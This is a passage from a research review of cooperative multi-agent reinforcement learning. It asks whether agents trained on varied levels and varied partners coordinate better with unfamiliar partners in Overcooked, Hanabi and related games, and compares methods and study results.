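Each kind of agent does better on levels closer to those it trained on, so the objection about the reused walls is largely right. The cross-environment agents learned to handle new arrangements of equipment within five floor plans, which is a much narrower ability than cooking in any kitchen. However, Ruhdorfer and colleagues call their retraining a preliminary analysis, and a score so close to zero could also have a technical cause. Another group should therefore repeat the test.

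Unsolvable kitchens explain little of the difference on the standard levels. If a quarter of the random kitchens are unsolvable, an agent that trains on them wastes about a quarter of its steps, but the cross-environment agents trained for more than seven times as long. The borrowed walls probably matter more, because they gave the cross-environment agents constant practice with narrow loops and dividing counters, while the benchmark's own generators increasingly produced open rooms.

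McKee and colleagues had already avoided both problems. Their generator made kitchens with random floor plans that were always solvable and were not copied from any test level. After 3 billion steps, agents that had trained on at least 1,000 of these kitchens did about as well in new ones as in their training kitchens. Ordinary self-play can thus produce competence across floor plans, at least when the new kitchens come from the same generator as the old.

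The dispute concerns new kitchens much more than new partners. Ruhdorfer and colleagues normally use the 32 levels to test agents with their own copies, and an agent's failure to cook with its own copy doesn't show how well it would cooperate with strangers. The objection also doesn't undermine the comparison in the standard kitchens. Even if the cross-environment agents were partly familiar with those kitchens, they still did better with strangers than agents that had trained in those exact kitchens. The objection does narrow the kind of generality that can explain the benefit, which came from training on many variations of the test kitchen. No one has shown that practice in very different kitchens would have the same effect.

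### One network for every size of Hanabi

Varying the number of players in Hanabi is another way to broaden training. The rules stay the same for two to five players, but the best strategy changes. With more players, for instance, the team has the same eight hint tokens but more hands to describe. Earlier learning agents could each play with only one number of players. Their networks received the game as a long string of ones and zeros and chose from a fixed list of actions, and both the string's layout and the list's length depend on the number of players.

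Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, replaced both with text. A template describes the tokens, the cards on the table, the other players' hands and what the agent knows about its own. Another player adds a few more lines and leaves the rest unchanged. Each action is also a short phrase, such as "reveal blue 2" for telling player 2 which cards are blue. A small language model turns the description *s* and each legal action *a* into lists of numbers, f(s) and g(a). In its simplest form, the network then estimates the value of each action by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

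Q(s, a) = f(s) · g(a)

The agent can score as many actions as the game allows, so one network can play with any number of players. The agent learns entirely through self-play.

Sudhakar and colleagues trained one version of their agent on a single size of the game and another on all four sizes at once, with the same training budget. They paired both with two-player agents from three other methods, including Other-Play. They report that the version trained on all sizes "seems better" with these unfamiliar partners, and suggest that its training exposed it to a wider range of strategies.

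Their other tests do not support this. When the two versions joined teams whose members had trained on various sizes, the single-size version did better in two-player games and the all-sizes version did better in five-player games, with similar results overall. When agents played with other seeds of their own version in games of three to five players, the single-size version did particularly well. Each method had three seeds, so small differences in either direction mean little. Training on all sizes enabled one network to play well at every size and did not harm cooperation with strangers, but it did not consistently improve that cooperation.

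The larger gain appeared even in agents trained on a single game size, so breadth cannot explain it. In two-player games, these agents scored about as well with agents from other seeds as with their own copies, which is rare for self-play in Hanabi. To find the cause, Sudhakar and colleagues built an intermediate agent that read the text but still chose from the old fixed list of actions. It did better with strangers than an agent with neither change, but worse than one with both. The researchers suggest that text makes equivalent situations look alike, since swapping two colours changes only a few words. Ma and colleagues' card game is further evidence that design matters, because the only design tested that clearly beat chance in cross-play processed each action together with the visible cards. A change in an agent's inputs and network can thus make it both more general and better with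 strangers, without either ability causing the other.

### Do varied levels make conventions useless?

Jha and colleagues explain their results by arguing that varied levels keep agents from settling on conventions that work only in one layout. If the green squares never move, a rule such as "red goes up" earns the full reward. If the squares move in every episode, that rule usually fails, and agents stop using it as they train. A rule that works on every level has to refer to the task itself, for example "take the square that your partner is not heading for". Since the task is the same in all runs, agents from different runs should learn similar rules and should therefore be able to coordinate.

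Maps of where agents went in Counter Circuit lend this some support. One self-play agent had learned to walk clockwise and another anticlockwise. Each kept to a fixed route that included at most one of the two pots, and they struggled when paired. A cross-environment agent moved around the kitchen more evenly, spent most time near both pots, both onion piles, the dishes and the serving area, and could work with either self-play agent. The researchers note that covering the kitchen evenly proves nothing by itself, since an agent moving at random would do the same. They place more weight on the time spent near useful equipment, which suggests that the agent had learned the separate parts of the job and could do whichever one its partner left.

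But as in the corridor example, varied levels can only eliminate conventions that stop working when the level changes. The rule "red takes the square further to the left" works for almost any placement of the squares, but another training run could learn the opposite rule, and the two rules conflict.

Zhang and colleagues, whose own method adds varied partners, trained agents on many levels of a foraging game in which two players earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals. The agents did well on held-out levels, where the goals were in new places, but lost part of their score when they played with an unfamiliar partner. This is close to a direct test of the claim, because it measures cooperation with new partners in agents that were already competent on new levels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that varied levels alone did not stop the agents from forming such conventions.

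They found similar differences in Overcooked. In one Counter Circuit situation, an agent holds an onion just below the right-hand pot and faces left. Some cross-environment agents tended to move left, while others tended to turn to the pot. Training on varied kitchens had not led the separate runs to play the same way, though a difference in one situation need not lower a team's score.

An extra version of Dual Destination suggests that conventions clash more when a game has more solutions. Jha and colleagues added a pair of pink squares, so a team could succeed on either colour, in four possible arrangements instead of two. The cross-environment agents' score with strangers on the fixed level fell from 0.931 to 0.404, though they still did better than the population method (0.251) and self-play (0.083). The extra options may also have made the game harder to learn, so clashing conventions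 may not explain the whole drop. But the drop should have been much smaller if training on varied levels had removed every arbitrary choice.

The maps of Counter Circuit also fit an explanation that does not involve conventions. An agent that has trained all over the kitchen has experienced more of the situations a new partner might create, whereas an agent with a fixed route may perform poorly when a partner forces it off that route (see "Do agents fail with strangers because they reach unfamiliar states?").

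## Does generality remove the need for varied training partners?

If training on many levels were enough to make agents good partners, adding varied partners should help little. Zhang and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with Cross-Environment Co-Play, which varies both levels and partners. It builds on Cross-Environment Cooperation, which varies the level but pairs each agent only with a copy of itself. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha and colleagues had already tried varying both and got poor results with standard networks, so the new method gives the network something extra to learn.

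### Training in two stages

In the first stage, several agents each train in self-play across many generated levels. The researchers freeze six of them and add versions saved early, midway and late in training, so the pool varies in skill as well as in habits. In the second stage, a new agent *c* trains with partners *p* from this pool, on levels *m* from the same generator. It maximises

J(c) = E_m E_p[ S(c, p, m) ]

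which averages over levels and partners together.

The new agent also has to predict what will happen next. Its memory condenses everything it has observed in the episode into a list of numbers, z. Another part of the network uses z and the agent's own action aₜ to predict the next state, and training penalises it by

L = E[ −log P(sₜ₊₁ | z, aₜ) ]

where P is the probability that the network gave to the state that followed. If that probability was 0.9 the penalty is 0.11, and if it was 0.5 the penalty is 0.69. The full objective is J(c) − λL, where λ sets the weight of the prediction task.

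The next state depends on both the agent's action and its partner's. If the partner is about to drop an onion into a pot, a correct prediction has to include that onion. The network can therefore predict well only if z contains information about what the partner is likely to do, and the agent uses the same z to choose its actions.

### New goals and new partners

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in their foraging game, where both players must stand on the same goal. They held out some goal positions and some partners, then tried every combination of familiar and new. All the methods did well when the goal positions and the partner were both familiar. Ordinary self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goal positions were new. Agents trained with broad self-play (self-play across many levels) handled new goal positions but did worse with a new partner. When both were new,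 these agents scored about half as much as those trained with Cross-Environment Co-Play.

In the corridor example, an agent that always goes left earns the full reward with its own copy, no matter how many levels it trains on, so self-play gives it no reason to watch where its partner is heading. Training with a mixed pool of partners gives it a reason, because always going left fails with every partner that goes right.

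The game is unusually hard for broad self-play because every level offers the same arbitrary choice between two goals. Overcooked has fewer such choices, so varied partners might matter less there.

### Kitchens and 73 people

Zhang and colleagues trained both cross-environment methods without the five standard Overcooked levels, and trained the other methods separately on each of those levels. Cross-Environment Co-Play still had the highest average return, both in cross-play and with behaviour-cloned models of people. On 100 generated levels that no agent had trained on, the single-level methods failed, and Cross-Environment Co-Play again beat broad self-play.

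The cross-play result may overstate how well the new method performs. The researchers describe a single pool of training partners, so the agents they paired with each other had probably all learned from the same six partners. That would make them more alike than agents from fully separate runs. The method also uses more computation. Each agent trains for 3 billion steps, so six partners and one new agent need 21 billion, seven times as many as a single self-play agent.

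People are a better test because they had no connection with the pool. Each of the 73 participants played on either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, spending 200 steps with each of six kinds of agent in random order. On both levels, teams with Cross-Environment Co-Play agents earned significantly more than teams with any other kind, including broad self-play. Participants also rated these agents more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way. The results are good evidence that broad agents can improve further, but they don't establish which method works best with people, because the study left out E3T, which had scored higher than broad self-play in the human study by Jha and colleagues.

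It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the varied partners. The prediction task accounts for some of it, since cross-play scores fell clearly when Zhang and colleagues removed that task. They did not report results for a self-play agent with the same prediction task, which would have isolated the effect of the partners.

### Does the agent recognise its partner's skill?

Zhang and colleagues tested what the new agent had learned about its partners by training a simple classifier to predict from z whether a partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. For an agent trained with Cross-Environment Co-Play, the predictions were better than chance and improved as the episode went on. The same test on the memory of a broad self-play agent showed no such pattern.

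The researchers then applied the classifier to games with people. The participants it placed in the late stage reported the most experience with Overcooked, although the match was only approximate. The agent also predicted people's movements better than chance, and did so more accurately in games where the team scored well.

An agent's memory can contain information that never affects its play, so the researchers also compared its actions. They recorded 8,000 episodes with partners from each stage and looked at states that occurred with partners from all three stages. On every standard level, every agent's choice of action in the same state depended on the partner's stage. In one Coordination Ring example, the upper pot holds two onions and the right-hand pot holds one. With a skilled partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the nearer, right-hand pot and leaves the partner to bring the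 last one. With a beginner, it tends to turn to the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

This is better evidence of adaptation than a high score, which an agent could get by doing most of the work itself. It also fits the argument about foraging, because a self-play agent gains nothing from tracking skill when its partner is always exactly as skilled as it is. But the classifier tested only for skill, and two equally skilled cooks may follow different conventions, such as circling the kitchen in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that z captures a partner's broad level of skill rather than its specific intentions.

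This kind of learning may not require the prediction task. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) found that agents with a simple memory and no extra prediction task could still learn to model their partners when the situation required it.

### An ordinary pool of partners

The partner pool for Cross-Environment Co-Play was not unusually varied. Zhang and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how differently the partners in each pool acted in the same states. The table gives the average divergence over the five standard levels and the lowest divergence for any pair of partners. Higher numbers mean greater differences.

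| Partner pool | Whole pool | Most similar pair |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | 0.299 | 0.089 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| Maximum Entropy Population training | 0.336 | 0.005 |
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.079 |

The method's lead over these rivals therefore did not come from partners with more varied actions on the standard levels. More likely explanations are the varied levels, the prediction task and differences that this measure does not capture.

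Coordination Ring is an example of such a difference. The new method's pool had the lowest divergence of the four there, 0.245, compared with 0.384 for Fictitious Co-Play. Yet when carrying an onion out of the bottom left corner, some of its members set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. That choice matters a great deal to a partner in a narrow loop, but it barely affects an average over thousands of states.

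The table also doesn't show whether a broad agent would gain from a more varied pool. To test that, researchers would have to change the pool while keeping the levels and the network the same. Zhang and colleagues expect more varied partners to help, and they list their pool's limited variety among the method's weaknesses.

### Choosing levels and partners together

Cross-Environment Co-Play draws its levels and partners at random. You, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, instead selected the pairs that gave their agent the most trouble. They generated 6,000 solvable kitchens and used frozen earlier versions of the agent as partners, up to eight in all. For each partner *p*, the method stores up to 1,000 levels on which the team scored worst. It then favours the partner with the lowest score on any stored level:

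next partner = argmin_p min_m S(c, p, m)

When training with a given partner, the agent mostly replays levels where the pair scored low, with some new levels mixed in. Paired with a model of human play, it did better than agents trained with three other methods on all five test levels, none of which it had trained on. In a study with 20 people, it scored highest on all but the hardest of the five levels.

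The other methods included self-play on random levels, so combining harder levels with varied partners did improve on broad self-play. But the choice of levels explains part of the gain. When the researchers made Robust PLR, a self-play method, favour low-scoring levels too, its results with the human model also improved on all five. MAESTRO, originally designed for competitive games, also trains with past versions of the agent but selects pairs of levels and partners by regret. In cross-play it did worse than self-play on random levels, so adding partners to varied levels is not enough if the method selects unhelpful pairs. The researchers also concede that an agent's past versions are too similar to teach it many different strategies.

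*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains an agent without a stored population of partners. Like E3T, it makes each partner by mixing the agent's own policy with random actions. E3T fixes the share of random actions, ε, whereas Unsupervised Partner Design draws a new value between 0 and 1 for each partner. Some partners' random actions also favour particular moves, such as going left. The method generates 8,192 partners at a time, the agent plays ten games with each, and the 512 partners whose returns vary most are kept. Suppose every game with one partner earns 20 points, while half the games with another earn 0 and half earn 40. Both average 20, but the variances are 0 and 400, so the method ranks the second higher. The agent can already succeed with that partner but doesn't do so reliably, so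 it still has something to learn.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues first trained agents on each of the five standard levels separately. They tested the agents with partners that included simple scripted cooks, planning programs, players that moved at random or stood still, and agents trained to work well with their own partner but badly with others. Unsupervised Partner Design averaged 94.4 points, compared with 76.8 for E3T, 67.8 for Maximum Entropy Population training, 45.2 for Fictitious Co-Play and 40.4 for self-play. It still averaged 90.0 without the selection step, so most of its advantage came from the range of partners. Unsupervised Partner Design also earned the highest returns in a study in which 12 people played 144 games.

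A second experiment, which also varied the levels, is the most direct numerical test of whether broad training needs varied partners. The agents trained on randomly generated kitchens in a five-by-five version of the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge. The joint method scored each pair of level and partner by the variance of its returns divided by the square of their mean, so that kitchens with higher returns would not dominate. The researchers then tested the agents with new partners on three held-out levels.

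| Training | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels, own copy as partner | 41.4 | 20.3 | 12.7 | 23.9 |
| Random levels, random partners | 86.4 | 53.6 | 9.7 | 49.9 |
| Selected levels, E3T partners | 81.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 44.0 |
| Levels and partners selected together | 97.0 | 60.0 | 17.1 | 58.9 |

(The published averages differ by up to a point from the means of the three columns.)

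The first two rows both use random levels, but training with generated partners doubled the average return, which suggests that generality alone was not enough. Selecting the pairs added another nine points. However, the agents in the first row were not very competent, so they are a weak example of what broad self-play can do.

The choice of test partners also favours the generated training partners. Practising with partners that act partly at random gives an agent a clear advantage when a test partner wanders about or stands still. Because these training partners are noisy copies of the agent, they need not follow conventions that differ from its own. Their random actions also lead the agent into situations it would otherwise not meet, so the gain may come partly from wider state coverage.

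Ruhdorfer and colleagues also tried selecting the pairs with the lowest returns, as You and colleagues had done. This favoured almost entirely random partners and unsolvable kitchens, and learning stalled. The rule was safer in the earlier experiment because every kitchen had a solution and every partner had learned at least some cooking.

### Partners that avoid part of the game

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* introduced a method called State-Blocked Coordination, which keeps the level fixed and produces varied partners by making parts of the game unattractive to them. It picks a state s̃ that has come up in training and penalises the partners for approaching it:

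r′ = r − α / (d(s′, s̃) + ε)

Here r is the game's own reward, s′ is the state the partners have just reached, and d is its distance from the blocked state. α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is now a small constant that prevents division by zero. A partner that would normally walk clockwise might learn to go the other way if the blocked state lies on its usual route. As training continues, the method less often blocks essential states, such as picking up a dish, because partners that avoid them aren't useful for training.

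The new agent trains half the time with a copy of itself and half the time with these partners. It receives only the ordinary reward and isn't told which state its partner is avoiding. The partners behave as if the kitchen had an extra obstacle, while the agent has to work with them in the original kitchen. Varying the partners in this way therefore resembles varying the levels.

The first test was a game in which four agents start in the centre of a grid and must cover four goals. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals. Self-play agents scored 990 with their training partners but only 77 with unfamiliar ones. With unfamiliar partners, agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored 236, and those trained with State-Blocked Coordination scored 957.

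In Overcooked, it had the highest cross-play score on four of the five standard levels and came within six points of the best on the fifth, Asymmetric Advantages. In a study with 40 people, it also scored highest with human partners on all five levels, with the fewest collisions per delivery.

This work also measures the effect of the partners separately from that of a prediction task, although only for agents trained on one level at a time. Removing the network that predicts the partner's next action lowered the average cross-play score over the five levels from 278.6 to 226.0. Removing the state-blocked partners instead lowered it to 126.4, a considerably larger drop.

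### Where varied partners help most

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* also tested broad self-play agents, trained with the published code for Cross-Environment Cooperation. They scored lower in cross-play than the state-blocked agents on every level, but they were also worse at cooking on those levels. On Counter Circuit, for example, they earned only 82 points with their own copies, while the state-blocked agents, which had trained on that level, earned 246. A fairer comparison is the share of its self-play score that each kind of agent lost when it played with agents from other seeds. The percentages below are calculated from the published averages.

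| Level | Self-play on one level | Broad self-play | State-Blocked Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0% | 11% | 1% |
| Coordination Ring | 86% | 14% | 5% |
| Forced Coordination | 95% | 28% | 17% |
| Counter Circuit | 80% | 37% | 32% |

Broad training without varied partners removed most of the loss on Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, and more than half of it on Counter Circuit. Adding varied partners reduced the loss further, but by much less. Scores differed widely between seeds, so the small differences between the last two columns are uncertain. The table covers only partners from the same method, because the broad agents' input format was incompatible with the test against other methods.

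The need for varied partners depends on the task. Broad self-play leaves little room for improvement where one way of working is clearly best or the players can stay out of each other's way. In foraging, where every level poses the same arbitrary choice, agents trained with broad self-play earned only about half the achievable score. Counter Circuit falls between these cases because its layout rules out some routines but still allows several that conflict with each other.

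The need for varied training partners also depends on who the new partners are. Broad self-play agents lost almost nothing in Cramped Room when paired with one another, but in the experiment by Ruhdorfer and colleagues, training with generated partners more than doubled the score there. The test partners in that experiment included incompetent ones, which an agent never meets in self-play once it has learned to cook. On Forced Coordination, where a partner who acts at random can stop all the work, training with randomly generated partners did not improve the score, and only the method that selected levels and partners together beat broad self-play.

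Training time also matters. In the state-blocking study, training one broad agent took about 44 hours, while State-Blocked Coordination took about two and a half hours per kitchen. At those rates, training separately with varied partners is faster for up to about 18 kitchens, provided the builder knows in advance which kitchens the agent will face. If the kitchens are unknown, broad training is necessary, and the builder has to decide whether to add varied partners to it.

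Even in a varied pool, the training partners are fixed and don't adapt to the agent as people do. *NestRL* (2026) tested whether this matters in another foraging game. Agents trained with fixed partners by existing methods succeeded 93% to 95% of the time with fixed partners, but their success rates fell by 37 to 55 percentage points when new partners also adapted to them. An agent trained with adaptive partners lost only 8 points. Adding a few adaptive partners to broad training may therefore prepare agents for work with people better than adding more fixed ones.

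## Do agents fail with strangers because they reach unfamiliar states?

Varied levels and varied partners both lead an agent into more kinds of situation during training, and that alone might explain why they help. A stranger who leaves a plate on an unusual counter, or reaches the pot three steps early, can put a self-play agent in a state it hasn't learned to handle. An agent trained in thousands of kitchens is more likely to cope. If this explanation is right, that agent scores higher with strangers only because unfamiliar states disrupt it less. It may be no better than a narrowly trained agent at working out what its partner intends or settling who does what.

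Gessler and colleagues tried to measure how much of the Overcooked gap comes from agents reaching unfamiliar states. They name three possible causes of a gap between self-play and cross-play. An agent may play badly because its training was unstable or settled on a weak policy. It may play well only in the states it usually reaches, so that small differences in a partner's timing or movement disrupt its play. Or the two agents may have learned conflicting conventions, in which case they fail even if each has practised in every state. Gessler and colleagues count only conflicting conventions as a true coordination problem. A cross-play score cannot separate the three causes, because a missed delivery lowers the score by the same amount whatever caused it.

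### A failure with nothing to coordinate

Their Button Game isolates brittle play. Alice sees a pet, either a cat or a dog, and presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N bulbs. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the pet. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The bulb that lights is

bulb = 2a + b

where a is the number of the button, counting from 0, and b is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. An even-numbered bulb therefore always means a cat and an odd-numbered one a dog, whichever button Alice presses. Alice cannot mislead Bob, and they have nothing to agree on.

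Suppose there are five buttons and Alice settles on button 3 in training. Bob sees bulb 6 for cats and bulb 7 for dogs, and learns to guess correctly every time. A different Alice presses button 1, which lights bulb 2 or 3, and Bob has had little or no practice with either. If he guesses no better than a coin toss, the pair's expected score falls from 10 to 0.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents separately, and the agents did well with their own partners but failed with partners from the other pairs. The researchers then trained another Bob with an Alice that pressed buttons at random. This Bob had practised with every bulb and guessed correctly with every Alice. The original ten pairs show the same pattern of scores as the corridor agents, but wider practice is enough to fix Bob's failure with unfamiliar partners, while it would not necessarily help the corridor agents.

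### Practising in the states that strangers create

Overcooked agents fail in similar ways. Gessler and colleagues tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. They found that even in Cramped Room, the simplest level, a person could stop the agents from making soup by leaving plates on several counters. The agents stood in corners or repeatedly put down and picked up an onion, although they could still have carried out every step of making soup.

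To find out how much of the gap such failures cause, the researchers used a method called state augmentation. They trained ten agents on each level as follows:

1. Pair every agent with every other and play several episodes.
2. Save every tenth state from those episodes in a shared store.
3. Train each agent separately in self-play, starting every episode from a state drawn at random from the store.
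4. Repeat the cycle until it has run ten times, using the same total number of training steps as ordinary self-play.

The agents practise in states that strangers created but never train with a stranger, so they have no direct chance to agree on a convention with one. The table compares them with ordinary self-play agents.

| Level | Ordinary cross-play | Ordinary gap | Augmented self-play | Augmented cross-play | Augmented gap |
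|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

(The published gaps can differ by a point from the rounded scores.)

With augmentation, no pair of strangers failed completely on any level. On Counter Circuit, strangers made seven soups an episode instead of three. The gap on Forced Coordination almost disappeared, so most of the failures there probably came from unfamiliar states rather than conflicting ways of handing over food.

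Across the three levels that had a gap to begin with, augmentation removed a little over half of the total, reducing it from 283 points to 123. Gessler and colleagues write that it nearly closes the gap on all levels, but on the other two, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, strangers still score about a quarter less than agents in self-play. They are more cautious in their conference abstract, where they write that the results "suggest" poor state coverage as the main cause.

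Part of the remaining gap on Coordination Ring reflects differences in skill. About half of the augmented agents scored roughly 220 points, much the same as ordinary agents, while others found faster routines that scored around 300. If five agents are slow, five are fast, and a mixed pair works at the slower pace, self-play averages 260 and cross-play 238, a gap of 22. The measured gap was 71, so differences in pace probably explain less than a third of it.

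Conventions may account for some of the rest. Gessler and colleagues suggest that Coordination Ring has two equally good strategies, presumably the two directions round the loop. Agents that use different directions put each other in unfamiliar states, because an agent used to clockwise traffic has rarely met its partner head-on. The conflict between conventions then leads to failure through brittle play in those states. Practice in such states can teach an agent to recover from a clash without preventing it.

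State augmentation should do little about a pure clash of conventions. Even if the ten corridor agents started every episode face to face, each would still practise with a copy that passes on its own side, and they would still score 4/9 with strangers. It is therefore fair to attribute most of the improvement in Overcooked to better coverage, but the size of the effect is uncertain. All ten agents start from the same stored states, which may push them towards similar routines and make coverage look more important than it is. However, ten rounds of sampling may miss many states in a large kitchen, so the results could also understate the importance of coverage. The stored states also include some from games with the eventual test partners, which is reasonable for a diagnosis but not possible for designers who train their agents independently.

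### What average scores had missed

Four years earlier, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, had found the same weakness using unit tests, a method borrowed from software engineering. In a unit test, a programmer specifies an awkward input and the correct output, then checks that the program produces that output. Knott and colleagues put Overcooked agents in situations where a person could easily see what to do, ran each test 50 times and counted the successes. Their tests fall into three groups.

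| What the test checks | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with unusual states | A finished soup is standing on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| Coping with unusual partners | The agent is blocking its partner's path | Move out of the way |
| Coping with unusual partners, using memory | The partner has stopped moving | Take over the partner's tasks |

In a test of unusual states, the right response is about the same with any partner, but in the other two groups of tests it depends on the partner.

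The researchers trained agents with simulated human partners on four new levels. Some agents began each training episode from a state recorded in a game between two people. Starting from these states generally raised their scores on the unit tests, but their average reward with 20 held-out partners stayed the same or fell. No trained agent scored above 65% on the tests. A planning program with hand-written rules scored 86% on unusual states and 95% on the partner tests that did not need memory.

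The average score barely reflects these failures because each one is rare. If a team loses 100 points in a situation that arises in one game in 50, fixing the problem raises the average by only 2 points, and a slightly slower routine could cancel out that gain. Without the fix, the agent would fail about 20 times in a thousand games. Training also tends to leave such weaknesses in place. Knott and colleagues suggest that once an agent has found a routine that earns reward, it has no incentive to explore the rest of the game.

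Gessler and colleagues obtained higher cross-play scores by changing the starting states in a similar way. One likely reason is that they took their states from games with the partners they later used for testing, whereas Knott and colleagues took theirs from games between people and tested with artificial partners.

Knott and colleagues also argued that true robustness, especially to unusual states, would require training on varied layouts. Cross-Environment Cooperation later trained agents this way, and they succeeded with strangers in Overcooked, as one would expect if unfamiliar states were the main obstacle.

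### What OvercookedV2 adds

Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. They argue that when players can see everything, each can work out a good joint plan from the current state, and they fail only if they choose plans that clash immediately. Such clashes can still greatly reduce scores, as in the fully visible four-goal game from *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, where self-play agents lost over 90% of their score with strangers. But most Overcooked levels have few good plans to choose between.

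Their replacement, OvercookedV2, hides information from the players. In their experiments, each player sees only two squares in every direction and starts in a random position. The kitchen has more than one ingredient. A display shows which dish to make, but only nearby players can read it. The recipe can change after each delivery. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Without that penalty, a player could ignore its partner and alternate between the two possible dishes.

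As in Hanabi, hidden information gives agents a reason to invent private codes. An onion on the middle counter might mean "cook onions" in one pair and "cook broccoli" in another. An agent that has seen every arrangement of the kitchen still can't tell which code a new partner uses.

The benchmark has three kinds of level, each in a simple and a harder version. Grounded Coordination includes a button that displays the recipe for a few steps, with a small points penalty for using it. The game fixes the button's meaning, so strangers can rely on it, but self-play agents learn private codes to avoid the penalty. Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, only a signal after a correct delivery. Partners have to agree on a code during the episode, for example by trying a signal, checking whether the right dish followed, and keeping or changing the signal. In Demo Cook, the uninformed player has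 to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner puts in the pot.

The table gives the results for ten agents per method. The self-play score in the last row comes from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), which reprints the original results.

| Level | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Augmented self-play | Augmented cross-play | Other-Play cross-play |
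|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 | 4 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 | −9 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 | −3 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 | −30 | 137 | −12 | −11 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 | 47 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 192 | 60 | 62 |

On the first four levels, ordinary agents paired with strangers averaged below zero, which is worse than the score for serving nothing. State augmentation reduced the average gap over the six levels by roughly a fifth (from about 188 points to 152), compared with more than half on the original levels. The gap shrank most on the simple version of Demo Cook, where the cross-play score rose by 76 points. It shrank almost as much on the wide Test-Time Protocol level, but mainly because the self-play score fell. Other-Play, which shuffles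 the ingredients so that agents cannot give them private meanings, did little better.

Poor play is the first cause of a gap, and Fictitious Co-Play gives an example. On the simple Demo Cook level, its agents averaged 22 points in self-play and 1 in cross-play. The gap is small, but the agents had barely learned the task.

The failure of state augmentation here is good evidence that state coverage is not enough, but it doesn't prove that conflicting codes cause all the remaining loss. The program clears the agents' memory at the start of each episode, so an agent starting from a stored state sees the kitchen a stranger left behind but not the behaviour that led up to it. Unfamiliar sequences of events may therefore still confuse the agent. A narrow view also makes it harder to keep track of a partner. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting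 Intention of Partner*, taught agents to estimate where a partner they couldn't see was and what it would do next. Their method, which also used more varied simulated partners, had the highest average scores in three other games with restricted views.

### Later results on the new levels

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a game that is almost the reverse of the Button Game. Two players must each pick the same card out of five. They have seven steps to point at cards before choosing in private, but ordinary agents cannot see where their partner points. These agents see only the cards and whether it is time to choose, so a stranger cannot lead them into an unfamiliar state. Self-play agents still matched perfectly with their own copies but only at the rate of chance with strangers. Other-Play agents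 did no better than chance even with copies, because shuffling colours and positions had removed the arbitrary conventions and left them no other way to agree.

Benintendi and colleagues developed a method, MATE, that gives each agent a map of what its partner's network is focusing on. Training encourages the agent to focus on the objects its partner will turn to next. MATE agents picked the same card 87% of the time with copies and 82% with strangers. But they need a partner that shares such a map, and the researchers tested them only with other artificial agents.

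On the simple Demo Cook level, MATE scored 143 in self-play and 132 in cross-play. Most of the progress since 2025, however, came from a much simpler change. Gessler and colleagues had placed each agent's view within a grid of the whole kitchen, while Benintendi and colleagues centred it on the agent. Other-Play's cross-play score rose from 47 to 117. Benintendi and colleagues credit the new view, and believe the old format let agents form conventions tied to fixed positions. A centred view also makes a familiar situation look the same anywhere in the kitchen, so better coverage could explain the gain too. A poor cross-play score can therefore depend heavily on how the agent receives its observations, even on a level designed to test coordination. Benintendi and colleagues tested only this level, the one where state augmentation had helped most.

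The best results so far come from programs written by language models. Chirra and colleagues had each model write and revise programs in six separate runs, then paired programs from different runs. In this cross-play, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored between 130 and 218 across the six levels. They scored 172 and 218 on the two Test-Time Protocol levels, where no method in the original study had exceeded 23. Strangers can therefore solve levels on which wider state coverage had made little difference (see "Do language-model agents cooperate better with strangers?").

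### Is coping with unfamiliar states part of cooperation?

If general agents do better with strangers mainly because they cope with unfamiliar states, one could call the link between generality and cooperation a confound. In the Button Game, Bob doesn't need to know anything about Alice, and he would make the same mistakes if a machine lit the bulbs. Fixing those mistakes improves his general competence, even though the improvement shows up in a test with partners. It should therefore help little in the corridor or in much of OvercookedV2, where an agent can be familiar with the current state and still choose the wrong action.

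But strangers are also a major source of unfamiliar states. A cook that freezes because a plate is on an unexpected counter is a poor partner, even if its conventions match everyone else's. The abilities to handle unusual states and to work with unfamiliar partners may develop together. Knott and colleagues found that starting training episodes from states in human games, without changing the training partners, raised scores both on the tests of unusual states and on the partner tests that required memory.

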